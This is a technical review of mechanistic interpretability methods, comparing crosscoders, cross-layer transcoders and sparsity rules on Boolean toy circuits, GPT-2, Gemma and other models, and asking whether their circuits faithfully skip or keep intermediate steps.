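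Gradual profiles are also weak evidence for cross-layer superposition, since later layers may only amplify a concept that one layer built. Suppose a feature's decoder norms at layers 5, 6 and 7 are one third, two thirds and 1. A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by deleting MLP 5's contribution. If the three MLPs each compute a third of the concept in parallel, the concept still reaches two thirds of its strength by layer 7. If the later layers only amplify it, the concept never appears. Lindsey and colleagues also say that interpreting gradual formation would need circuit analysis.

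### Features before and after one MLP

Lindsey and colleagues looked at one step of this process with the crosscoder that reads the residual stream before an MLP and reconstructs both that stream and the MLP's output. For each feature, they computed the share of its decoder norm on the output side:

$$r_i = \frac{\|d_i^{\mathrm{out}}\|}{\|d_i^{\mathrm{in}}\| + \|d_i^{\mathrm{out}}\|}.$$

The features fell into three clear clusters by share: those present only before the MLP, those present on both sides, and those present only in the output, which the MLP appears to have newly computed. Some features in the first and third clusters may also be weakly present on the other side, since a penalty on summed norms can reduce a weak decoder vector to zero.

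The shared features help explain the drift. Among features with a share between 0.3 and 0.7, the input and output directions had a weak positive correlation on average, with wide variation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that MLPs relay many features without transforming them nonlinearly, but write them along a different direction. Because the MLP's output adds to the stream, even one such step can noticeably change a feature's direction. If the output vector is as long as the original and has a cosine similarity of 0.2 to it, their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.77 to the original.

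### Reading and writing in cross-layer transcoders

In a CLT, each feature reads at one known layer, so researchers can count the active features that read at each layer. Zhuo and colleagues did this for their Qwen3 CLT, whose 36 layers share a limit of 360 active features per token. An even split would give each layer 10. Most layers from 10 to 22 had 12 to 14, with a peak of 14.36 at layer 16, and the last layer had 0.90.

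Differences in how hard the layers are to reconstruct explain much of this pattern. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer exactly 10 active features, reconstruction was worst in the middle of the model. Across layers 5 to 27, a layer's error in this test correlated at 0.85 with the number of features it received when layers competed for them. The early layers were an exception. Layer 3 received 13.8 features although its output was easy to reconstruct, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to how easily an early feature can write to every later layer. The last layers need few features of their own because these earlier features partly reconstruct their outputs.

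How much of a CLT feature's writing goes to later layers is a separate question. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measure it for a feature that reads at layer $\ell$ as

$$\frac{\sum_{m > \ell} \|d_i^{\ell \to m}\|^2}{\sum_{m \ge \ell} \|d_i^{\ell \to m}\|^2}.$$

In two publicly available CLTs, one for the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B and one for the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B, the ratio was generally above 0.8 at the four reading layers examined in each. But a distinct group of features in the late layers had ratios of about 0.5. The encoders of these features closely matched the input direction of a single neuron in the MLP's hidden layer. A neuron writes only to its own layer's output, so a feature that imitates one would be expected to write mainly there.

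High ratios such as 0.8 are roughly what an even spread would produce. A feature that wrote equally to every layer it could reach would have a ratio of 0.96 if it read at the first layer of the Gemma model. At the latest reading layers examined, the ratio would be 0.88 for Gemma and 0.75 for Llama. In per-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that features unlike any neuron stayed closer to their random starting weights. If the same holds for CLTs, some of the writing to many layers may be left over from initialization.

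### Two measures of coherence

Decoder norms describe only where a feature writes. In an acausal crosscoder, where it reads is just as open, and Demou and colleagues measured the two separately. They trained crosscoders on the residual stream at eight consecutive middle layers of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma2-2B. Their norm coherence measures how widely a feature writes:

$$c_i^{\mathrm{n}} = \frac{\sum_\ell \|d_i^\ell\|}{\max_\ell \|d_i^\ell\|}.$$

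It is 1 if a feature writes to a single layer and 8 if it writes equally to all eight.

Functional coherence measures how widely a feature reads. Let $a$ stand for a token's activations at all eight layers, and let $M_\ell(a)$ be the same activations with layer $\ell$ set to zero. The sensitivity of feature $i$ to that layer is its average relative change in activation, and functional coherence compares the total sensitivity with the largest:

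$$S_i^\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\left|\frac{f_i(a) - f_i(M_\ell(a))}{f_i(a) + \epsilon}\right|\right], \qquad c_i^{\mathrm{f}} = \frac{\sum_\ell S_i^\ell}{\max_\ell S_i^\ell}.$$

The constant $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ prevents division by zero. The measure is meaningful only if it is averaged over tokens on which the feature is active. On other tokens, zeroing a layer could switch the feature on and produce an enormous ratio.

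On Pythia-410M, standard crosscoders had an average norm coherence above 7 and an average functional coherence of about 2. Demou and colleagues conclude that the features write to nearly all the layers but depend on only one or two.

The low value does show that the feature's input is concentrated, though not necessarily in just two layers. Suppose an activation of 10 is the sum of 5 from one layer and about 0.71 from each of the other seven. Zeroing the main layer halves the activation, and zeroing any other reduces it by about 7 percent, so functional coherence is again 2. Zeroing a layer also removes its average activation, not just its information about the token, so a layer that contributes the same amount on every token would look important even though the encoder's bias could replace it. Replacing the layer's activation with its mean instead of zero would avoid this.

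The high norm coherence is weaker evidence of what the crosscoder has learned, because it is already high before training. Demou and colleagues initialize the weights as independent random numbers with the same variance at each layer. With 1,024 coordinates per layer, as in Pythia-410M, an untrained feature's eight decoder vectors are almost equally long, and its norm coherence is about 7.8. An average above 7 after training therefore shows mainly that training did not concentrate the norms in a few layers.

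Little in this setup would have concentrated the features in a few layers, since BatchTopK doesn't penalize decoder norms. A penalty on summed norms would have lowered norm coherence. In the earlier four-layer example, where the perfect decoder lengths are 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, norm coherence is 2.0 under a count-based rule and 1.6 after the summed-norm penalty shrinks the decoders.

### Sharing weights and masking layers

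Demou and colleagues attribute the narrow reading to two properties of standard crosscoders. The weights for different layers are not connected, and the loss does not discourage a feature from relying on a single layer. Their factorized masked crosscoder (fmxcoder) addresses both.

The factorization builds each encoder weight from three small matrices. For coordinate $j$, feature $i$ and layer $\ell$, the weight is

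$$w_{i,j}^\ell = \mathrm{Tr}\big(G^{(1)}_j\, G^{(2)}_i\, G^{(3)}_\ell\big),$$

where the trace $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the middle matrix belongs to the feature. All the features share the other two sets, so changing a shared matrix during training changes many features and layers at once. The decoder has the same structure with its own matrices.

The factorization that Demou and colleagues call low-rank constrains the encoder only slightly in their main experiments, which match the standard crosscoder's number of parameters. On Pythia-410M, a standard feature's encoder has $8 \times 1{,}024 = 8{,}192$ free parameters. In the factorized version, the feature's own matrix has $302 \times 27 = 8{,}154$, which the shared matrices turn into the 8,192 weights. The set of weights the encoder can represent is therefore barely smaller, and the main effect is probably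 on how the weights change together during training.

Masking sets each layer's input to zero with probability 0.05, independently for each token, while the crosscoder still has to reconstruct all eight layers. About a third of tokens lose at least one layer. A feature that reads a single layer disappears on 5 percent of the tokens where it should be active. A feature that reads all eight equally usually loses only an eighth of its activation when masking affects it. Ignoring thresholds, its expected squared error from masking is about one sixth that of the single-layer feature.

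Functional coherence roughly doubled when factorization and masking were combined, but it stayed near 2 with factorization alone or with masking on a standard crosscoder. The increase is partly built in, because training with masking rewards features that survive the same operation the measure uses. It shows that the method changes how features read, but other tests are needed to determine whether the features are better.

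Squared error fell substantially compared with the standard crosscoder:

| Model | Single-layer SAE | Standard crosscoder | Factorized | Factorized and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Gemma2-2B | 1.58 | 3.29 | 2.03 | 2.07 |

Demou and colleagues also tested how well a single feature could identify a text's category in six classification tasks, such as recognizing its language or the sentiment of a product review. The average F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into a percentage, were:

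| Model | Single-layer SAE | Standard crosscoder | Factorized | Factorized and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma2-2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Factorization accounts for all the improvement in both tables. Masking slightly increased the error on three models and lowered F1 by 5 to 9 points on all four. In further runs on Pythia-410M, a masking probability of 0.10 raised functional coherence to about 4.1, but F1 fell by up to 14 points. Reading more layers therefore did not make individual features better classifiers in these tests.

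Demou and colleagues also measure separation by the Wasserstein distance between a feature's activations on texts inside and outside a category. Factorization increased this distance by one to three orders of magnitude on most models. These increases are hard to interpret because the distance grows in proportion to the activations, and the scale of the activations is arbitrary without decoder normalization.

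A language model, GPT-4o-mini, also judged whether the tokens that most strongly activated each feature shared a meaning or only a surface pattern, such as punctuation. It labeled these numbers of features, out of 16,384:

| Model | Semantic, standard | Semantic, fmxcoder | Surface, standard | Surface, fmxcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 160 | 2,045 | 2,948 | 5,934 |
| Pythia-410M | 128 | 1,324 | 3,184 | 9,074 |
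| Pythia-1.4B | 399 | 1,195 | 8,693 | 8,925 |
| Gemma2-2B | 405 | 3,319 | 6,624 | 4,153 |

The fmxcoders in this table used both changes, so the counts do not show how much masking contributed. Surface features also became more common on three of the four models. On GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, about 80 percent of the standard crosscoders' features received neither label, so much of those dictionaries may have been poorly trained.

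The idea that features that read from many layers are more meaningful rests mainly on selected examples from one fmxcoder on Gemma2-2B. A feature for US states and cities had a functional coherence of 6.9, while a digit detector had 1.0. Their norm coherence was similar, at 6.7 and 5.8. But a digit is obvious from the token itself, so its detector may need only one layer. Comparing functional coherence with the judge's scores across all the features in a dictionary could test this idea.

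### What the poor results say about crosscoders

The SAE baseline here differs from the one in Anthropic's loss comparison, which may be why the results seem to conflict. In Anthropic's comparison, an acausal crosscoder beat separate SAEs with the same total number of features. Demou and colleagues instead reproduced their baseline with the settings of *PolySAE* (2026), an earlier paper by Koromilas, Demou and colleagues on SAEs whose features interact. Each SAE in that paper has 16,384 features, with 64 active on each token, and covers one layer of its model. The crosscoder has the same number of features but covers eight layers. Eight such SAEs would have 131,072 features in total, with 512 active on each token.

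The SAE baseline therefore has no more features in total than the crosscoder, but it has eight times as many for each layer it covers. A higher error for the crosscoder is not surprising, then, and it does not show that eight SAEs with 16,384 features between them would do better. On Gemma2-2B, the SAE covers layer 19 and the crosscoder covers layers 9 to 16, so their raw errors are not directly comparable.

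The choice of sparsity rule also affects the probing baseline. *PolySAE* reports an average F1 of 75.9 for the TopK SAE on Pythia-1.4B, compared with 64.6 for the BatchTopK SAE used as the baseline here. On Pythia-410M, the scores are 71.2 and 65.0. The factorized crosscoders without masking still outscore the TopK SAEs on all four models, but those with masking fall below them on both Pythia models.

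The comparison between the standard and factorized crosscoders is fairer, because both cover the same layers with the same number of features and a similar number of parameters. Multiplying out the small matrices turns any factorized crosscoder into a standard one with identical outputs. The standard crosscoder could therefore have matched the factorized crosscoder's lower error, but training did not produce those weights. Both used BatchTopK, so the sparsity rule cannot explain the difference.

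The factorized crosscoders are good evidence that neighboring layers share much of their content. On Pythia-410M, the factorized crosscoder without masking explained 99.2 percent of the variance across eight layers, as much as the SAE explained at one layer with the same number of active features. On Gemma2-2B, the crosscoder explained 86.3 percent and the SAE 87.0 percent, although for different layers. The factorized crosscoders had a functional coherence of only about 2 on Pythia-410M, so one set of features could describe many layers without each feature reading from many of them.

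It is uncertain how far these findings extend to other crosscoders. Demou and colleagues ran each main configuration once, with BatchTopK and 16,384 features, and left L1 penalties, JumpReLU and much larger dictionaries to future work. Their study therefore does not test the summed-norm penalty. None of the penalties compared earlier includes the encoder vectors, so they can affect how widely a feature reads across layers only indirectly, by changing what the feature writes.

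### When narrow reading is a fault

Reading from more layers helps if each layer supplies independent evidence. Suppose a concept is equally clear at eight layers, and the interference at each layer has a standard deviation of 1. Averaging all eight readings reduces that standard deviation to 0.35 if the interference is independent between layers, but only to 0.96 if the interference has a correlation of 0.9 between every pair of layers. Because the residual stream carries earlier contributions forward, neighboring layers probably share much of their interference, and one good layer may be almost as informative as all eight.

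Even a feature for a concept that several MLPs build jointly could get the complete signal from one later layer, because Demou and colleagues read from the residual stream, which already contains the sum of those MLPs' outputs.

Features in causal crosscoders read from few layers by design. In the weakly causal crosscoders that McDougall and colleagues released, features have a functional coherence of exactly 1, however many layers they write to. Low functional coherence is therefore a fault only if the crosscoder was meant to pool evidence from several layers.

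An acausal feature that reads from only a few layers is not necessarily causal. For example, a feature that reads only layer 15 but writes to layers 8 to 15 uses later information to reconstruct earlier layers. Functional coherence does not distinguish it from a feature that reads only layer 8 and writes to the same layers, but the individual sensitivities $S_i^\ell$ do, because they show which layer each feature depends on. Comparing these sensitivities with the decoder norms would show how many features in an acausal crosscoder already behave like weakly causal ones.

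## Causal dictionaries tested against known circuits

Causal dictionaries rule out explanations in which an effect comes before its cause, but they still allow many circuits. If a model computes concept B from A and then C from B, a dictionary that skips B and connects A directly to C also respects the order of the layers. Researchers need a model whose circuit they already know to check whether a dictionary has kept the middle step.

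### A two-step circuit built by hand

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests CLTs on a small Boolean model. The researchers set its weights by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, so there are only 16 possible combinations. The model consists of two MLPs with residual connections and has no attention. The first MLP has four neurons:

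$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

If a is true and b is false, $e = 1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ and $f = 0$. If a and b are equal, both neurons are 0. The sum $e + f$ is therefore 1 when a XOR b is true and 0 otherwise, and $g + h$ does the same for c and d. The second MLP has a single neuron,

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1),$$

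which is 1 if both XORs are true and 0 otherwise. All nine values have their own directions in the residual stream, so superposition plays no part.

A JumpReLU CLT with 32 features per layer, trained on the 16 inputs, reconstructed the outputs of both MLPs perfectly. Only eight features were ever active, all of them assigned to the first MLP. Four correspond to the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and they write both the intermediate values and the final answer. Each of the other four detects that one XOR is false and cancels that XOR's intermediate values. Together, the eight features form a lookup table from inputs to outputs.

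A single layer is enough for such a table because one threshold can pick out one combination of inputs. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$ is 1 when a and c are true and b and d are false, and 0 for the other 15 combinations.

Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed the model perfectly, and they kept both steps. The second transcoder read only e, f, g and h, and was active only when both XORs were true, like the model's own neuron. It could have built a lookup table from the original inputs, which were still in the residual stream, but training did not produce one.

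### How much the shortcut saves

The researchers blame the sparsity penalty, under which an extra decoder vector on an active feature is nearly free while a second active feature is not. Counting active features shows how far this explanation goes in the Boolean model. The first and last rows below are calculated from the model's definition, and all three dictionaries reconstruct it perfectly:

| Dictionary | Both XORs true (4 inputs) | One true (8 inputs) | Neither true (4 inputs) | Average L0 |
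|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the model's five neurons | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.25 |
| CLT as trained | 1 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | about 2 |
| One feature for each input with a nonzero output | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

The last row supports the explanation. A pure lookup table with 12 features is sparser than a faithful copy and leaves out the second step. But the trained CLT had more active features than a faithful copy would have. Training produced a shortcut that was not the sparsest one, so a lower count cannot be the whole reason for that solution. The researchers report that the second layer became inactive only with enough sparsity pressure and enough features, which suggests that the penalty contributed.

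### Cutting the handoff between layers

In the decoder weights, a skipped step can look like a successful merger, since in both cases an early feature writes to several later layers. In the original model, a successful merger corresponds to cross-layer superposition, where the MLPs contribute to one concept in parallel, while a skipped step corresponds to a multi-step computation, where a later MLP reads an intermediate concept and computes a different one from it.

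The study proposes to tell the two cases apart by removing the intermediate concept from the later MLP's input and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In the Boolean model, this means removing e, f, g and h from the second MLP's input. Its neuron then computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(0-1) = 0$ for every input, so the model always outputs "false". If two MLPs had instead each computed half of a concept from the original inputs, the second would still write its half, and the removal would change nothing.

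Cutting the handoff weakens the result even when the second MLP merely strengthens a single concept that the first one wrote, so this test alone cannot establish separate steps. The study therefore also compares directions, and treats an intermediate that is largely perpendicular to the later output as unambiguous evidence of separate steps. This evidence is weaker than the study claims, because Lindsey and colleagues found that MLPs seem to relay many features along a different direction without otherwise transforming them. Checking when each concept is active also helps. In the Boolean model, e is active on four inputs and i on only two of those, so they cannot be the same concept in two directions.

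Ordinary ablations can miss a skipped step. Suppose a CLT feature writes B at layer 5 and C at layer 9, but the model computes C from B. Suppressing the feature at layer 5 removes B, so the model no longer computes C. The loss of C then appears to confirm the direct edge in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graphs had predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good evidence that the graphs identify which features influence which, but a graph that skips steps could produce an equally high correlation.

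Their interventions also suppress some handoffs. In this experiment, they fixed the MLP outputs at the feature's own layer and the next two to precomputed values, which overrides anything those MLPs would have passed to one another. They did this because adding a feature's decoder vectors at every layer could count its effect twice. Adding B at layer 5 makes the model compute C, and the decoder then adds C again at layer 9. Purely parallel contributions would not double this way, so measuring the excess could serve as a rough test for handoffs or amplification.

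Cutting a handoff is harder in a language model than in the Boolean model. Directions overlap, so removing one concept from an MLP's input also removes part of others. The model may also use direct and indirect paths at once. When Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues traced how Gemma 2 2B completes "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", they found a path through features for Texas as well as direct paths from Dallas to Austin. Cutting the Texas step might only weaken the answer, and a graph showing only the direct paths would be incomplete rather than wrong.

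### Signs of skipped steps in GPT-2 and Gemma

If CLTs skip steps in language models too, their early layers should have more active features than the early layers of per-layer transcoders. The researchers tested this by training a CLT on GPT-2 Small with 10,000 features per layer, 100 million training tokens and an average of about 12 to 15 active features per layer (L0). As a control, they trained per-layer transcoders in the same way, including a loss summed over all the layers. The CLT's L0 was often more than three times higher in the first layer than in later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had a similar L0 in every layer.

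The control makes it unlikely that the activations caused the imbalance. However, a faithful CLT could be just as uneven. Suppose a token has nine concepts that start at layer 0, and each later layer adds three new ones. A CLT that reads every concept at the layer where it starts would have three times as many active features at layer 0 as at each later layer, even if it skips nothing. Not all CLTs have this profile. In the Qwen3 CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained, the number of active features per layer peaked at layer 16 of 36.

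A second experiment compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B built with a publicly available CLT to graphs built with the per-layer transcoders from Google's Gemma Scope release. The prompts were split equally between memorized texts, prompts written for the experiment and sentences from the internet. Their number is 60 in the study's text but 45 in the plot's caption. For each graph, the researchers added up the positive edges from features in each layer and plotted the running total. The total rose roughly in a straight line with depth for the per-layer transcoders, whereas nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1 for the CLT.

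Part of this gap comes from how the two graphs assign credit. Suppose the MLPs at layers 1 to 25 contribute equally to one concept that favors the output. Per-layer transcoders assign 4 percent of the credit to each layer, while a CLT feature that reads at layer 1 and writes to all 25 layers assigns 100 percent to layer 1. The two dictionaries also came from different training projects. Even so, it is hard to believe that features in Gemma's first two layers determine almost everything it does, so the result is a reason to check CLT graphs of this model against interventions.

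### The MIT license

The most detailed comparison uses the MIT software license, which Gemma 2 2B has memorized. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the per-layer graph, two groups of late features combine to produce this word. One promotes any form of "sell", such as "sold" or "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs.

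The features in the second group are also active outside the license. The researchers generated 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and the features were active at the expected positions in 11 of them but were not active in any of the 20 control prompts. Steering these features in the negative direction made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". In an invented license with a similar list, the same intervention shifted its predictions towards words such as "publishing" and "licensing".

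The researchers found no counterpart to this group in the CLT's graph. That graph also contained a feature for saying "sell" and one active on exactly the commas in this list, but both connected mainly to features in layers 0 and 1 that detect particular tokens or are active almost everywhere. The CLT graph therefore suggests that the model looks the word up, while the per-layer graph suggests that it uses general grammar for much of the prediction and memorization to correct it.

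The steering results favor the second account, because changing those directions changes the model's output on new text in the expected way. They are weaker evidence about how the model normally processes the license, since steering a direction can affect the output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. The researchers acknowledge that the CLT could be right and the intermediate structure could be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

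One reader objected that this might be a single CLT that happened to miss a single feature. Lange, one of the researchers, replied that the loss encourages CLTs to miss such features, and that the team was working on more cases. Lange also mentioned that CLTs fail on memorized sequences, which is unexplained and hard to reconcile with the lookup account, since those sequences should be the easiest for a dictionary that favors lookup tables. The abstract of the version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, mentions no new experiments and still describes the evidence from language models as preliminary.

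### A circuit that researchers had already traced

Causal dictionaries can also be tested on GPT-2 Small, which wasn't built by hand but has a circuit that is already partly understood. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model has to complete the year with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found MLP neurons that promote years later than the one in the prompt and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with about 590,000 features on the model, picked the features that most affected the answer to this prompt, and then varied the starting year.

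The CLT found features that are clearly related to the task, and many of the most influential ones were in later layers. The feature with the strongest effect on the answer "18" reads from layer 8 of 12. So this CLT did not move the whole computation to the start of the network.

However, the individual features did not closely match the known neurons. The neurons adjust to the starting year across a wide range. Some of the top CLT features promoted large numbers whatever the starting year, while others worked only in a narrow range. One affected the answer only for starting years from 6 to 14, and another only for 11. Goodfire's researchers compare the narrowest features to special-case lookups. Their selection method may exaggerate how narrow the features are, since choosing features by their effect on a prompt about 1711 favors features specific to numbers near 11. Averaging over many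 starting years, as Hanna and colleagues did, might have found more general features.

### Does a lookup table scale?

The obvious objection to the Boolean model is that it is small. With 16 inputs, a table of special cases is also small, but it grows quickly as XORs are added. A model that combined ten XORs instead of two would need 20 neurons in the first MLP and one in the second, while a table with one feature for each true combination would need $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ features. With 20 XORs, the table would need more than a million. The researchers accept that larger problems may force a dictionary to represent the intermediate steps.

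Language is easier for a dictionary to handle than this calculation assumes, because some combinations are far more common than others. A table can cover the frequent ones and leave the rest to other features. It can also use coarse categories. For example, Ameisen and colleagues found CLT features in Claude 3.5 Haiku for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Grouping by final digit reduces the 10,000 pairs of two-digit numbers (counting leading zeros) to 100.

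It is unclear whether such features are faithful. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues point to evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, and they suspect that transcoders break this geometry into separate table entries. However, Ameisen and colleagues note that earlier work found similar arithmetic heuristics in language models.

A model with known components that also handles ordinary language would help settle such cases. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built one by training a five-layer model on short children's stories and allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active on a token. Most of the neurons they examined respond to a recognizable concept, and each neuron writes a known vector. They then trained an SAE and a per-layer transcoder on the third MLP, giving each the true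 number of features and the true L0. The average cosine similarity between each true vector and the closest learned vector was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE.

The transcoder's normalized error was only 1 percent, yet there was still a sizable gap between the learned vectors and the real ones. The comparison did not include a CLT, but this model would be a good one to test a CLT on. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons are enough to give "eat" at least 95 percent of its original probability. They run from word detectors in the first layer, through neurons for hunger, to neurons in the last three layers that promote verbs. A CLT that kept no features for those last three layers would clearly have skipped steps in the model's computation.

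### Does the circuit matter if the outputs agree?

Another reader argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested trying the Boolean model on values other than +1 and −1. The researchers' published results cover only the original 16 inputs, but the calculation is easy for an idealized table with four features like $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$. Let $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$. In the original model, $e = 2 + 1 - 1 = 2$ and the other three intermediate values are 0, so $i = 2 - 1 = 1$. In the table, the feature above is $2 + 1 + 1 - 1 - 3 = 0$, and the other three are also 0. A transcoder feature that added e, f, g and h with equal weights, as the model does, would give the correct output for this input.

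Lange agrees that a faithful replacement should behave like the original on new data, but considers faithfulness the stronger requirement. Two models could multiply every pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would be identical, but a description of how one works would be wrong about the other. Lange therefore rejects the idea that a one-layer CLT could be faithful to the Boolean model, even with perfect reconstruction, because the real circuit has two steps.

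The disagreement narrows if interventions count as new inputs. The CLT predicts that erasing e, f, g and h before the second MLP will leave the answer unchanged, but in the real model it makes every answer false. Researchers deciding which part of a model to monitor or remove need such predictions to be right, even if the two circuits agree on all ordinary text.

### Unfaithful features within a single layer

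Skipping layers is only one way for a dictionary to depart from the model's mechanism. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives an example with one layer, which he presents as preliminary. The model takes the absolute value of each number in its input vector, using two neurons per coordinate:

$$y_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_j) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_j).$$

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs recovers these neurons almost exactly. Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, account for 5 percent of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detects $p$ and writes $p$, and it rotated the features for the first three coordinates so that they were inactive on $p$. The original model does not treat $p$ differently from other inputs.

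Sparsity explains the change, because the faithful solution needs three active features for $p$ and the memorized one needs only one. Olah found that memorized features depend on the product of how often the input repeats and how strong the sparsity pressure is. Common phrases and boilerplate text repeat often in language data, so a per-layer transcoder could memorize them even if the model handles them by general rules.

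The mistake shows up in how the output responds to small changes. Suppose the memorized feature is $p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(p \cdot x - 2)$, which writes exactly $p$ when the input is $p$. If the first coordinate rises from 1 to 1.1, the true output begins $(1.1, 1, 1)$, but the feature writes $(1.1, 1.1, 1.1)$. The table of all such responses is called the Jacobian, and Olah added a penalty on the difference between the Jacobians of the MLP and the transcoder:

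$$\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{transcoder}}\|_F^2.$$

Computing the full matrices would take a lot of compute, so training compares their effects on random vectors instead. The penalty removed the memorized feature, but some of the other features stayed slightly rotated. Olah does not expect a perfect match to be desirable in a real model, because superposition adds many small responses to the Jacobian that do not correspond to the concept being computed.

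The same penalty would not transfer easily to a CLT. If an early feature writes part of MLP 9's output, that part doesn't respond to changes in the residual stream just before MLP 9. Matching MLP 9's Jacobian would therefore discourage the CLT from skipping steps, but it would equally discourage it from legitimately merging parallel contributions.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found a related weakness in per-layer transcoders for real models. In Gemma 3 4B, the transcoders matched the MLP's Jacobian mainly through features that copy individual neurons. In late layers, keeping only the most active neurons matched it at least as well as the whole transcoder. Most of the features that were stable between training runs were also neuron copies. Of the 32,000 features at layer 22, about 9,800 had a close match in a second run, and 7,600 of those were copies of neurons. Per-layer transcoders kept both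 steps of the Boolean circuit, but these results make them an unreliable standard for judging CLTs in a language model, because both graphs may be wrong where they disagree.

### What carries over to residual-stream crosscoders

None of these experiments used a weakly causal crosscoder, so we can judge its faithfulness only by analogy. The architecture allows the same shortcut. In the Boolean model, a feature that reads the four inputs could write the intermediate values to the stream after the first MLP and the final answer to the stream after the second. As with a CLT, a count-based rule favors this directly, while a penalty on summed norms favors it only if dictionary features are scarce.

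A weakly causal crosscoder also has an easier alternative to the shortcut than a CLT does. Its later features read the stream after the model has computed the answer, so one of them can detect the answer directly, whereas a CLT feature has to predict it from the MLP's input. When an early feature can predict a concept only approximately, adding a later feature should therefore reduce a crosscoder's error more reliably than a CLT's. This suggests that crosscoders skip fewer steps, but nobody has measured it.

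Whether a crosscoder feature misleads a researcher also depends on the claim the researcher draws from it. If an early feature writes concept C at layer 9, its decoder vector accurately describes what the residual stream contains there on tokens where the feature is active. But the researcher would be wrong to trace C back to the early feature and conclude that no other concept was involved. Lindsey and colleagues found weakly causal crosscoders helpful for simplifying circuits, but left open how to validate the results.

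Crosscoders that cover only some of the layers, as those in Gemma Scope 2 do, can also hide the order in which the model computes concepts. If the model computes concept B and then concept C between two covered layers, both can first appear in the dictionary at the later layer, and the crosscoder cannot show which came first, whatever penalty it was trained with.

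## Experiments that change the sparsity rule

Researchers have compared sparsity rules most thoroughly in crosscoders that cover one layer of two models, rather than many layers of one model. They use these crosscoders on a base model and its chat-tuned version to look for concepts that chat-tuning introduced, which should appear as features that write only to the chat model. The algebra is the same as for two layers of one model, so these comparisons test its predictions.

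### Features that only seem exclusive

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, each with 73,728 features and about 100 active per token. One used the summed-norm penalty and the other used BatchTopK. They classified features by the relative difference between the two decoder norms:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_i^{\mathrm{chat}}\| - \|d_i^{\mathrm{base}}\|}{\max\big(\|d_i^{\mathrm{chat}}\|, \|d_i^{\mathrm{base}}\|\big)}\right).$$

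This is 1 for a feature that writes only to the chat model, 0 for one that writes only to the base model, and 0.5 for one that writes equally to both.

| Class | Range of $\Delta$ | Summed norms | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0 to 0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 0.4 to 0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 0.9 to 1 | 3,176 | 134 |

The summed-norm crosscoder seems to have found 24 times as many chat-only concepts, but the algebra gives two reasons to doubt this. First, complete shrinkage makes a concept that is merely weaker in the base model look absent from it. Second, a concept present in both models can end up in a chat-only feature while other features reconstruct it in the base model, because summed norms penalize this no more than a shared feature. Minder and colleagues call this latent decoupling. BatchTopK should reduce both problems. It doesn't penalize the length of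 a decoder vector, and it limits the number of active features, so two separate features use up more of that limit than one shared feature.

To find out which chat-only features are real, Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling. It takes the vector that feature $j$ writes to the chat model and finds the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations $h^{\mathrm{base}}$:

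$$\beta_j^{\mathrm{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \big\|\beta\, f_j(x)\, d_j^{\mathrm{chat}} - h^{\mathrm{base}}(x)\big\|^2.$$

Suppose the feature has activation 1 and a decoder vector of length 1, and the base model contains the concept at strength 0.8 on half of the tokens where the feature fires. Then $\beta_j^{\mathrm{base}}$ is 0.4. The same fit to the chat model gives $\beta_j^{\mathrm{chat}}$. The ratio $\beta_j^{\mathrm{base}} / \beta_j^{\mathrm{chat}}$ is near 0 for a chat-specific concept and near 1 for one equally present in both models.

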